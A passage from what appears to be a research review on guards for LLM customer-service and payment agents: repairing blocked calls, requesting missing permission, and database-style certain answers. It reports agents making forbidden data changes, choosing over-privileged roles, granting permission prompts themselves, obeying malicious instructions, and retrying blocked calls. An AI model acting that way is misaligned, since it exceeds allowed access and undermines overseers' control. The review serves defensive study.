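| The drop that leaves the fewest matching cars | 12.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Importance inferred from each answer separately | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Importance inferred from the whole conversation | 40% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Comparing requirements in pairs | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

The solver-style method did worse than chance because, according to Kurmaz, minimal-change methods tend to alter what is easiest to alter, not what the user is willing to give up. Inferring importance worked better for all three models, but in most cases the agent still dropped the wrong requirement. Kurmaz also trained Qwen3 8B on the task. On held-out cases from all the groups, training raised its accuracy from 40% to 56% when it judged importance from the whole conversation, and from 44% to 52% when it judged each answer separately.

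These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the users are artificial, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests a broader task, in which simulated users may withhold preferences, have flexible ones, want something impossible or develop new wishes during the conversation. The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is larger but still satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. One missed preference counts as a failure, though, and newer models may well do better.

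Skill with tools doesn't seem to be enough to tell which correction a principal would want. *UserBench* (2025) found that strong models used tools reliably but were unreliable at understanding needs that users only implied. Somewhat more encouragingly, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to the user, although their success varied a lot between tasks. But a guard that has to correct a payment silently can't learn the user's preferences this way.

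### Why a wrong guess can go unnoticed

A payment corrected on the basis of a wrong guess looks like a success, so it is harder to notice than a blocked payment, which someone will probably ask about. Suppose the guard acts on a model's wrong guess that the principal wants to pay Acme as much as possible today. It sends the payments for A and B, both pass the checks, and the log accurately shows $9,000 paid within the limit. The first sign of the mistake may be a late fee from Acme on C, and by then nobody may connect the fee with the guess.

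In Kurmaz's results, the solver-style method recommended a car in every case but rarely dropped the right requirement. The method that judged each answer separately sometimes dropped a requirement that didn't help and found no car. Kurmaz then added a fallback that kept dropping requirements until a car turned up. The visible failures disappeared, so counting only completed searches would have shown a large improvement, but the agent dropped the right requirement about as often as before.

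Checking the corrected action again doesn't catch this kind of error, because the action complies with the constraint. A second language model might question the guess, but if it sees the same request and history, it may well make the same mistake. Detecting the error takes information that the system did not use when it guessed, such as a due date, a contract or an answer from the principal.

A guard can also limit the damage from a wrong guess by letting the model choose only among corrections that explicit instructions leave open. If the principal has said that overdue invoices come first, the model only has to choose between {A, C} and {B, C}, and a wrong choice delays an invoice that isn't yet due. The log should record whether each preference came from an instruction or a guess. Someone investigating a late fee can then find the guess that led to it, and the system won't treat its own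 guesses as the principal's past choices.

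## How well does automatic repair of blocked agent calls work?

The most direct evidence comes from LeanGuard, the guard that Sankar and colleagues built in Lean. Its search found a permitted version of 88 of the 1,613 blocked calls, about 5%, but changing the arguments could not have fixed most of the others. Of the 252 calls blocked because of an argument's value, the search repaired 35%. The paper counts a change as a repair even if it isn't minimal. The search ran on recorded denials after the conversations had ended, so no agent received these repairs.

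### How LeanGuard decides

A LeanGuard policy can contain three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid rules a call out. The guard admits a call in context c if and only if

(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

The guard allows a call only if at least one permit p applies, every requirement r holds, no forbid f applies, and every check runs without an error. It therefore denies the call if data are missing, for example if it can't read an order's status. The context consists of the call, the relevant facts from the live database and the history of earlier calls.

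In an online shop, for example, the agent can process a return only if the customer has proved their identity, owns the order and has confirmed the return. The order must also be marked as delivered, and the refund must go to an allowed payment method. Some rules concern earlier steps, such as one that requires the agent to read the order's status first.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the guard admits a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The proof doesn't show that the policy itself is right. A language model helped draft the rules from written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand, so mistakes from that stage could remain despite the proof.

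When the guard denies a call, the search looks for replacement arguments that come from a finite list, pass EditOK (the written test of whether an edit preserves the user's intent) and make the call admissible. It has three steps:

1. Take up to 32 edited versions of the call, in order of preference.
2. Try to prove that the first version meets the conditions. Lean evaluates the checks directly where it can, and otherwise reasons with equalities and arithmetic.
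3. If the proof succeeds, return that version with its proof and stop. If it fails, try the next version.

The language model is not involved in this. Each proof holds only in the context where the search found it, so the guard would check a repaired call again.

### The customer-service test

The main experiment uses *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer in retail, airline or telecom support. Both the agent and the customer can use tools. In telecom, for instance, the customer has tools for their own device, while the agent has tools for the account. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes a retail or airline task only if the final database exactly matches the outcome expected from the user's request and the agent has told the user everything essential. A call that complies with every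 rule can therefore still fail the task.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times: without a guard, with a guard that only reported that the call had not run, and with a guard that also explained why. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed data when they had no guard, but no forbidden call ran with LeanGuard.

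The 1,613 denials come from both guarded conditions. They needed different kinds of fix:

| What the denied call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A change to the arguments | 252 |
| A different tool, one that belongs to the agent | 534 |
| Another step first, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

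In the largest group, telecom agents tried to use tools on the customer's device. Blocking alone was enough for the last two groups, which had 344 denials in all. Some denials may have been unnecessary, since two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the benchmark's own policy and 164 blocked calls broke only those rules.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can misuse agents. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had set the guard to allow only reading, and the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the harmless tasks lost required a change the agent had no permission to make, so editing the arguments would not have helped.

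### Which calls the search could repair

The search could repair a call only if someone had supplied edits to try. It had candidates for 205 of the 252 denials, which were other payment methods, bills, baggage charges or amounts of mobile data:

| Rule that the call broke | Denials | With candidates | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns (retail) | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Payment requests (telecom) | 58 | 58 | 4 |
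| Flight changes | 52 | 52 | 18 |
| Flight bookings | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Changing or exchanging items (retail) | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Payment (retail) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The success rate depends heavily on one rule. The search repaired 64 of the 65 denied returns, in each case by sending the refund to the order's original payment method. This edit is easy to find because the order records how the customer paid. Across all the other rules, the search repaired 24 of 187 calls, or 13%. Eighteen of those 24 were flight changes, which it repaired by charging a card instead of using a travel certificate.

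The four telecom repairs made a riskier kind of change. In one case, the smallest model requested payment of a bill that was not yet overdue, and the search proved that it could request the customer's overdue bill instead. A guard should usually avoid replacing one identifier with another, but here the replacement was plausibly what the agent should have done. In another task with the same bills, an agent that received an explanation made the same switch and solved the task.

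A search can fail even when a repair exists, because the right edit may be missing from the list of candidate edits. Most of the retail calls that changed or exchanged items had no such list. Finding the right item may require knowing what the customer wants, which can't be inferred from the payment methods in an account.

The search took a median of 2 milliseconds per denial and a maximum of 70. Checking a repair's proof took a median of 8 milliseconds. Loading Lean and its mathematical library accounted for almost all of the 43 to 50 seconds needed to process a file of denials, so a live guard would have to keep them loaded.

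Larger models had fewer denials that an edit might have fixed. The two smallest models accounted for 179 of the 252, while the 27-billion-parameter model accounted for only six, none of which the search repaired. Current agents often run on much larger models, which may rarely make the mistakes that this search repairs best. But these agents may also take on tasks with more complicated constraints, where even a capable agent can't tell in advance whether a call will pass.

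### Did the repairs match what worked?

In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent itself later made the call the search had found, and it solved the task in 16 of them (73%). It solved the task in 7 of the other 66 cases (11%).

This doesn't show that the repair caused the success, because the agents never saw the repairs. An agent that can find the right edit unaided is probably also better at the rest of the task. In some of the other 66 cases, the customer may have wanted something else, or the agent may have already made another mistake. The scoring also strengthens the association, because an agent that gives up on a required return can't reach the expected database.

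The 16 successes show that the search sometimes finds the same edit as a successful agent. But six agents made the repaired call and still failed, and seven succeeded without making it. To measure the effect of repair, researchers would have to give repairs to a random half of the agents after a denial and compare how many tasks each half solved.

### When the agent corrects its own call

The alternative is to explain the denial and let the agent try again. The two guarded conditions show how much this helps:

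| | Bare denial | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After a bare denial, the agent's next attempt at the action was the same call, denied again, in 30% of cases. Explaining the denial reduced this to 22%. The increase from 34 to 48 recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the increase in solved tasks could be (p = 0.13). Without a guard, the agents solved 72.7% of tasks.

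Four of the five models solved more tasks when denials came with explanations. The largest model solved fewer, 71.2% instead of 75.9%, but the explanations probably weren't the cause. Of the 43 tasks it solved only in the run without explanations, 35 had no denials in the run with explanations, so the model received no explanation in them. The simulated customer's replies vary from run to run, so the conversations can diverge before the guard denies a call.

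The higher count of repairs (88, against 48 recoveries) does not show that repair works better. Sankar and colleagues count a recovery when the agent meets a missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer or obtaining confirmation, and the blocked action then goes through. A repair changes the arguments, so the two methods mostly deal with different denials, and a guard could use both. Recoveries are also counted per action and repairs per denial, so an agent that repeats the same bad call three times can add three repairs to the total.

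Agents correct their calls much more often when the problem is a factual error. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a guard for coding agents that checks whether the things a command relies on, such as a file or a software module, exist. They took 100 faulty calls, 25 from each of four coding agents, and asked for a replacement after a warning that named the error. The replacement removed the error in 95 cases, but introduced a new one in 7 of those. Of the five failures, one repeated the mistake and four replaced a missing name with another that didn't exist.

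These constraints are facts about the agent's workspace, not limits on what it may do. If a test file isn't where the agent expected, the agent can often look up the correct path. There is no correct amount to look up under Acme's daily limit, so a 95% success rate here is weak evidence of how well agents would choose between invoices.

Correcting a call also doesn't guarantee a better result. Shan and colleagues replayed 79 coding tasks up to the first faulty call, then let the agent continue with the guard blocking such calls. Blocking saved 15.8% of the agent's time and 11.8% of the tokens it processed compared with the original runs, in which the guard only recorded its warnings. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. Without the guard, the faulty command would usually have failed, and the agent could have learned the same thing from the error message.

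Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured how often agents insist on a blocked call. Seven models, with between 26 billion and a trillion parameters, had to follow set procedures using simple arithmetic tools. The guard blocked a call that broke the procedure and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Agents rarely used this override:

| What the blocked call got wrong | Repeated unchanged |
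|---|---|
| Took the wrong branch of the procedure | 0.16% |
| Used an argument that didn't match the instructions | 4.08% |
| Came in the wrong order | 1.08% |
| Called a tool the wrong number of times | 0.50% |

These rates are far below the 22% and 30% for LeanGuard, but the measures differ. Elkoussy and Perez count only a repeat on the next turn, while Sankar and colleagues look for the next attempt at the same action, whenever it comes. The models are also mostly larger. Elkoussy and Perez recorded that an agent had "listened" if it didn't repeat the call, whether or not it found a correct one.

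Blocking with a warning made five of the seven models follow the procedures more closely, but it also made the final answers of five of the seven less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, followed the procedures more closely, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 71%. Average accuracy still rose by about two percentage points because the other two models improved a lot.

Explanations can help stronger models with customer service too, though mainly by getting them to refuse. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, used a second language model to read the whole conversation, check each call that would change data, and explain what was missing when it blocked one. They ran the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench four times and counted a task only if the agent solved it every time:

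| Agent | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that required a refusal | 26 tasks that required a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

With the guard, all three agents handled every refusal correctly. The tasks that required a permitted change matter more to a principal who wants the invoices paid, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on those, and by only two tasks.

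How a guard delivers an explanation can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with the same error messages placed at different points in the conversation. After a failed call, a model had to decide whether to retry it, correct it, or stop and tell the user. Llama models showed what the paper calls a "severe stopping failure" when the failed exchange was missing from the history. Keeping the exchange and adding the message as a new user turn avoided this, but no arrangement was best for every model. A repair search avoids this variation because its result doesn't depend on how a model responds to a message.

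### Shields in reinforcement learning

The idea of automatically replacing forbidden actions predates language-model agents. Sankar and colleagues trace it to 2017 work on "shields" in reinforcement learning. A shield monitors a system's actions and blocks or replaces any that would violate a formal safety specification.

If a robot is about to drive into a shelf, stopping and turning may both be acceptable, even if neither resembles the original action, because the robot can still continue towards its goal. In the invoice example, paying a different supplier would satisfy Acme's limit but leave Acme's invoices unpaid. LeanGuard therefore edits the agent's own call and tests whether the edit preserves the user's intent, whereas the safety filters described earlier look for the nearest safe action.

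LeanGuard's intent test is only as good as the rule someone wrote for it. The proof shows that an edit passes that rule and the policy, but not that the customer would accept it.

### What the first admissible edit hides

LeanGuard returns the first edit it can prove and stops, so any admissible edits further down the list stay hidden. Suppose a similar search had to bring the Acme payment within the daily limit of $10,000, with a list that put the largest permitted payment first:

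1. Pay A and B ($9,000).
2. Pay A and C ($8,000).
3. Pay B and C ($7,000).

All three edits comply, but the search would return only the first. If C is overdue, either of the others may be better, and the result wouldn't show that they existed. The proof could make the choice look more certain than it is, although it doesn't compare the returned edit with the others.

The order of the list therefore ranks all the candidates. If the list runs from the smallest change to the largest, the result is a smallest correction among those candidates, which comes close to a repair in the database sense. When two changes are equally small, the result is whichever comes first in the list. Whoever writes the list makes that choice for every later user, perhaps without noticing.

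This could affect the refunds, which make up most of LeanGuard's repairs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the retail rule from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A refund may go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so two edits would be admissible when the customer has a gift card. All 64 repaired returns used the original method. That is a sensible default, but a customer who has since closed the original payment account might prefer the gift card. The published counts don't show how many of the 64 returns involved a customer with a gift card.

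Sometimes neither edit is what the customer wants. Kamath and colleagues describe a test case in which a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to PayPal and says that any other arrangement is unacceptable. Refunding the card would satisfy the rule, but the customer has rejected that option. With the researchers' guard in place, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person. LeanGuard's confirmation rule should also stop an unwanted refund.

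The guard Agent-C tries corrections in an order set by the model instead of a fixed list. It checks a tool call while the model is writing it. If the call would break a rule, the guard goes back and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected version, until the model produces a compliant call or runs out of attempts. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. The model's probabilities can reflect what the customer said earlier, which a fixed list can't. But Agent-C also stops at the first compliant call, so it may miss a better one if the model ranks the options badly.

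LeanGuard could keep searching after its first success without taking much longer. In 117 cases it had candidates but could prove none of them, so it presumably had to try the whole list, and no reported search took longer than 70 milliseconds. A complete search would show whether one edit on the list is admissible or several are, but it would miss any admissible edit that isn't on the list. For example, if the gift card was never on the list, the search would still return the original payment method as the only option.

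## When should the permission be changed and the action left alone?

Deletion, value change and splitting all alter the action and leave the constraint as it is. Whoever owns the constraint can also resolve a violation by relaxing the constraint. If the principal set Acme's daily limit of $10,000, they can raise it to $12,000 for today, and the agent can then send its original payment. Some of the denials that Sankar and colleagues recorded likewise needed the customer's approval rather than different arguments.

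Database researchers have studied the same choice. *On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints* (Beskales, Ilyas and colleagues, 2012) considers a table of people and a rule that a person's full name determines their income. Three pairs of rows break the rule, but the two rows for Hong Li have different dates of birth, so the rule may be wrong. One can keep the rule and change three incomes, add the date of birth to the rule and change one income, or add the phone number as well and change none.

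Beskales and colleagues measure changes to the data and changes to the rules separately. A combination of changes is minimal if no other is at least as small on both measures and smaller on one. For the Acme payment, raising the limit by r dollars and cutting the payment by 2,000 − r dollars is minimal for every r from 0 to 2,000, so size alone doesn't determine which combination to choose. In a database, the choice depends on whether one trusts the data or the rules more, but for an agent it depends mainly on who has the right to change the rule.

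### Who can relax the constraint?

A traveller who tells an agent to spend at most $100 on a fare can change that figure, but can't waive the airline's refund rules or a legal limit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar distinction for language models. Users can override some defaults, for example by asking the model to roast them, but neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb.

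Many constraints belong to someone other than the principal, and that person may be able to relax them. For instance, an employee can't approve a payment above their own cap, but a finance director may be able to lift the cap if asked. A guard therefore needs a record of who owns each constraint, because the text of a rule like "no payment above $10,000" doesn't include it.

The owner can also decide in advance how far a permission may be extended. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with a small set of permissions and temporarily acquire more within an "envelope" set by its owner. The organisation's security staff set a separate "ceiling" that the agent can never exceed. In the invoice example, the owner might allow $10,000 a day normally and up to $12,000 when needed, while the company forbids anything above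 $20,000. The proposal is untested, but it would let the agent handle small excesses without asking the owner each time.

### The Authorization Closure Graph

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, built a guard that asks for missing permission and leaves the action alone. (They are a different group from the one behind *AgentSpec*.) The guard, ACG for short, keeps a graph of what the user has permitted and what each permission depends on. The graph has three kinds of node:

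| Node | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Something the user has permitted | Passenger B's fare may be up to $100 |
| Evidence | A fact from a trusted source | The airline quotes $80 for B |
| Consequence | A value computed from other nodes | Booking B will cost $80 |

An edge from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Each node has a version number, and each consequence records which versions it used. When a quote changes, the guard can therefore find everything computed from the old quote and update only that.

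A consequence can be up to date without being permitted. Three rules determine whether it is permitted:

- **Inherit:** the consequence adds nothing new, so it needs only the permissions it depends on.
- **Bounded:** it must also stay within a stated limit, such as a price cap.
- **Confirm:** it needs its own approval. If a user pays a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate, they lose $152, and agreeing to the booking doesn't count as agreeing to the loss.

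Only a trusted source can add evidence. Only an authenticated reply from the user can add, change or withdraw permission, so the agent can't raise its own limit.

When the agent proposes an action, the guard collects two sets. B contains the established reasons to reject the action, such as a broken business rule. M contains the missing items that the guard could still obtain. The outcome is then

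- **block**, if B is not empty;
- **minimal repair**, if B is empty but M is not;
- **authorize**, if both are empty.

An exceeded price cap goes into M because the user can raise the cap. A broken refund rule goes into B, and the user's approval cannot remove it. ACG has no separate category for the finance director's cap, so a developer would have to treat the director's approval as evidence for the guard to look up.

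### A $120 fare and a $100 cap

In the paper's running example, an agent books flights for passengers A and B, and B's fare has a cap of $100. B's original flight costs $80. The user then moves B's trip to Saturday, and the guard proceeds as follows:

1. It retires B's old date and the flight chosen for that date. Everything the user approved for A stays valid.
2. The agent proposes a Saturday flight, which costs $120. The guard computes the new payment, which is up to date but not permitted, because it exceeds the cap.
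3. The guard shows the user the exact booking, the price, the $20 excess and the fact that a higher limit would apply only to B.
4. If the user confirms, the guard raises B's limit to $120 and checks the same booking again.
5. Just before sending the booking, it checks that nothing it relied on has changed. The approval works once.

Wang and colleagues call this a repair, although the agent's proposed action stays the same. The usual corrections would not help much here, because the airline won't sell a $120 seat for $100, half a ticket is useless, and deleting the booking leaves B at home.

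But there might be a Saturday flight for $95. ACG doesn't look for one, because it only works out what the proposed booking is missing. The agent would have to find the cheaper flight and propose it as a new action. Otherwise, the user may approve an extra $20 without learning that it was unnecessary.

### Why the set of missing items is unique

When one approval is missing, others that depend on it are often missing too. Suppose the user hasn't approved B's travel date, two booking details that follow from the date, or the $152 loss on the certificate. The guard needs to ask only about the date and the loss, because approving the date also approves the two details.

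In general, write m′ ≺ m if m depends on m′ through "inherit" rules alone. The minimal repair set is

F = {m ∈ M : there is no m′ ∈ M with m′ ≺ m}.

F contains the missing items that don't inherit from any other missing item. Wang and colleagues prove that F is the only smallest set that accounts for everything in M. Since the graph is finite and has no cycles, tracing any missing item back through its missing predecessors eventually leads to a member of F. Any set that accounts for everything in M must include every member of F, because nothing else in M accounts for those members.

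An action can usually be repaired in more than one way. For example, dropping any one of A, B or C would bring the Acme payment within the daily limit, so there are three smallest repairs. ACG's requirements must all hold at once, so it has only one smallest repair. There would be more than one if the rules allowed alternatives, such as letting either the finance director or a deputy approve a payment.

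It also fails once the action may change. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) describes a travel planner that, when no plan fits, looks separately for the smallest workable change to the budget, the number of days, the month and the baggage limit. It runs the whole system on each candidate, so every change it offers comes with a working plan. But the user still has to choose between, say, a larger budget and a shorter trip. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a network link that can't join two regions. The system can suggest using another type of link or putting both machines in one region, and the user decides.

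A minimal set of missing items doesn't guarantee the shortest conversation, because the answer to one question can reveal the need for another. For example, the guard may find that a fare exceeds the cap only after looking it up. In one recorded test, a customer wanted to switch to a nonstop flight, which first required a $396 cabin upgrade. The switch then brought a $510 refund. The customer approved the two steps separately, although together they saved $114. A different plan might also have needed fewer questions, but the proof considers only one fixed action at a time.

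### Fewer unsafe actions, and sometimes more solved tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ACG on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Sankar and colleagues also used. Three models each attempted every task once, with a fourth model instance playing the customer. Two AI reviewers judged every change the agents made to protected data, and a person settled their disagreements. A task counted as unsafe if any such change broke the policy or lacked adequate permission.

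| Tasks and model | Solved, no guard → ACG | Unsafe tasks, no guard → ACG |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0% → 80.0% | 8 → 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 54.0% → 66.0% | 18 → 4 |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 72.0% → 72.0% | 23 → 2 |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.7% → 85.1% | 3 → 1 |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 67.5% → 69.3% | 15 → 1 |
| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 80.7% → 82.5% | 8 → 0 |

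Across the six settings, ACG reduced the number of unsafe tasks from 75 to 8 out of 492. The three other guards, AgentSpec, ToolGuard and Progent, left between 41 and 45 tasks unsafe. In one airline task, a customer asked to cancel a nonrefundable ticket and said an earlier representative had approved the cancellation. The agent without a guard cancelled the reservation. With ACG, the agent explained that the ticket didn't qualify and offered to pass the case to a person.

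The effect on task success is less clear. Success stayed the same in one setting and fell in another, where DeepSeek solved 97 retail tasks instead of 100. Across all three models, solved retail tasks rose from 269 to 270, and solved airline tasks rose from 97 to 109 out of 150. Each task was run only once, so differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance.

Further tests on the airline tasks help to show where the gains come from. These are the totals for the three models:

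| Version of the guard | Unsafe tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 49 | 97 |
| Checks actions, with only general feedback | 19 | 101 |
| Also requests what is missing, but forgets permissions between actions | 14 | 110 |
| Full ACG | 6 | 109 |

Asking for specific missing items seems to account for most of the extra solved tasks. Remembering permissions made the agents safer but did not help them solve more tasks.

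Wang and colleagues also separated the two ideas behind ACG, updating only what a change affects and asking only for the minimal set. The table shows unsafe airline tasks, again for the three models together:

| | Ask for everything missing | Ask for the minimal set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all permissions after a change | 18 | 21 |
| Cancel only the affected permissions | 16 | 6 |

Neither idea made much difference alone, but the combination did. The reason is unclear, because all four versions enforce the same business rules. Perhaps long or repeated requests disrupted the conversations. Dropping the separate approval of consequences, such as the lost $152, also raised the number of unsafe tasks from 6 to 18.

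### ClosureBench

Ordinary conversations rarely contain many changes of mind, so Wang and colleagues built a second test, ClosureBench. They took 13 actions recorded in the earlier tests and created 72 situations around each, giving 936 cases. In some, the user withdraws one or more permissions. In others, a fact changes and then changes back, or a business rule stops the action. Each case has scripted answers and a correct outcome, so the test doesn't use a language model.

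The guard has a budget for each case. Every missing item it asks about uses one unit, even if it puts several in the same message. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method reached the correct outcome without an unsafe action:

| Method | 0 items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approval | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Start again for every action | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
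| Cancel all permissions after a change | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 79.2 |
| Ask for everything missing | 37.5 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Skip approval of consequences | 37.5 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| ACG | 37.5 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Reusing old approvals was by far the most dangerous method, leading to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Starting again was safe but used up the budget on questions the user had already answered. ACG got 91.7% of the cases right with four items and 100% with eight.

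These figures are weak evidence of how much ACG would save in practice, because Wang and colleagues built the cases with chains of up to six inherited items, which the minimal set removes. If real permissions seldom depend on each other like this, asking for the minimal set would save little over asking for everything.

The main tests cover only two kinds of business, and a simulated customer may read a confirmation message more carefully than a busy person would. ACG's fixed confirmation message may have made approval easier for the reviewers to recognise. The most important limit is that developers specified by hand which facts, rules and consequences matter for each tool. If they had left out the loss on the certificate, the guard would not have requested confirmation of it.

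### Asking too easily and doing too little

If a guard can always request more permission, an agent has less reason to look for a way to work within the limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in which six chose a tool with more power than they needed in over 30% of cases.

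People don't reliably refuse such requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. Participants who reviewed each action let about 40% of the unwanted ones through. Those who first wrote rules let through about 60%, mostly by approving them when asked. For each type of action, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

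That choice matters for price caps as well. If a $100 cap means "ask me about anything above $100", a question about a $120 fare is appropriate. If it means "I can't afford more", the question pressures the user to reconsider a decision they have already made. A guard can apply the right meaning only if the user has recorded it, and Yan's results suggest that many people will choose "ask" without considering the consequences.

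An agent shouldn't answer permission requests for the user either. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents that operate a phone respond to these requests. During a calendar task, the agents granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it appeared to come from the calendar app, and never when the same request appeared to come from a music app.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest making repeated requests more expensive. Each temporary permission draws on a budget, at a price multiplied by

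h = 1 + λ · Σ 2^(−(t − tⱼ)/T),

where t is the time of the request and the sum covers all earlier requests, made at times tⱼ, including refused ones. The constant λ sets how much repetition matters, and the effect of each earlier request halves after time T. In their simulated example, a hijacked coding agent asks for access to another private project every minute. By the eighth request, the multiplier has reached 2.97. The agent can't afford the ninth, and the owner receives a single question about 22 projects, which looks suspicious. The drawback is that a hijacked agent could also drain the budget and hold up legitimate work.

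Asking too seldom also causes problems. If the guard drops invoice C without saying so, the principal may believe that Acme has received its $12,000. Asking would at least show the principal that the instruction and the limit conflict. Guessing is unreliable, since even the best method Kurmaz tested often dropped the wrong requirement.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents more often act when they should ask, or ask or propose a change when they should act. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when their constraints were unclear. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Its 4,320 problems require a model to act, ask a question or propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 cases that required a change, but 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should simply have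 acted. The difference may arise because the prompts in the second study offer asking and relaxing a constraint as possible answers, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to think of them itself.

Their rule is to propose a change to the constraints only when no permitted action satisfies the request, which is a sensible starting point. If constraint 1 is only a technical limit on single transfers, the guard can split the Acme payment and has no reason to ask for a higher cap. Under constraint 2, no permitted action pays all three invoices today, so asking for a change to the limit is reasonable if the principal owns it.

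The size of the request also matters, because a principal who approves it carelessly permits only what was asked. Raising B's cap by $20 for one booking puts $20 at risk. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that choosing "Always Allow" for one email with an attachment can authorise all future emails, to any recipient and with any attachment. A guard also shouldn't turn a series of single approvals into a standing one, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns, those approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. For Acme, the guard should ask for $2,000 above today's limit, for these three invoices only. If the principal doesn't reply, the limit stays at $10,000, and the guard should report which invoices are still open.

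## What should the user be shown when several corrections are equally small?

Database theory can avoid an arbitrary choice between equally small repairs. It keeps all of them and trusts only what they have in common. Wijsen illustrates this with a version of the timetable that records semesters instead of hours:

| Course | Teacher | Semester |
|---|---|---|
| CS402 | D. Maier | Fall |
| CS402 | J. Ullman | Fall |

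Each course can have only one teacher and one semester, so there are two repairs, each deleting one row. CS402 runs in the fall in both repairs, so that answer is safe, but Maier teaches it in only one, so that answer is not safe.

### The certain part

The certain part is what holds in every repair. For a question q and a database D, Wijsen defines the certain answers as

⋂ { q(R) : R is a repair of D },

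where q(R) is the set of answers in the repair R. For simple questions, a database can find them without listing the repairs. Wijsen turns "Which courses does Maier teach?" into "Which courses does Maier teach and nobody else?", and the database can answer that directly from the inconsistent table.

A total can be certain even when the underlying details are uncertain. In the table of suppliers where S2 appears twice, every repair contains two or three suppliers, although S2's status differs between repairs.

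The Acme invoices, A ($5,000), B ($4,000) and C ($3,000), work in the same way. Under constraint 2, the daily limit of $10,000, the repairs by deletion leave {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C}. No invoice is in all three, so no particular payment is certain, but every repair pays two invoices totaling at least $7,000. The guard can truthfully report this to the principal before anyone chooses a repair, but it can't instruct the bank to pay two unnamed invoices.

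In other cases, the guard can immediately make a payment that every repair includes. Suppose there is also an invoice D for $1,000. The repairs are then {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, because postponing D alone would still leave the total at $12,000. The guard can pay D immediately, and the remaining $9,000 is enough for any two of the other invoices. A stated priority can also make a payment certain, as it did for C when C was overdue.

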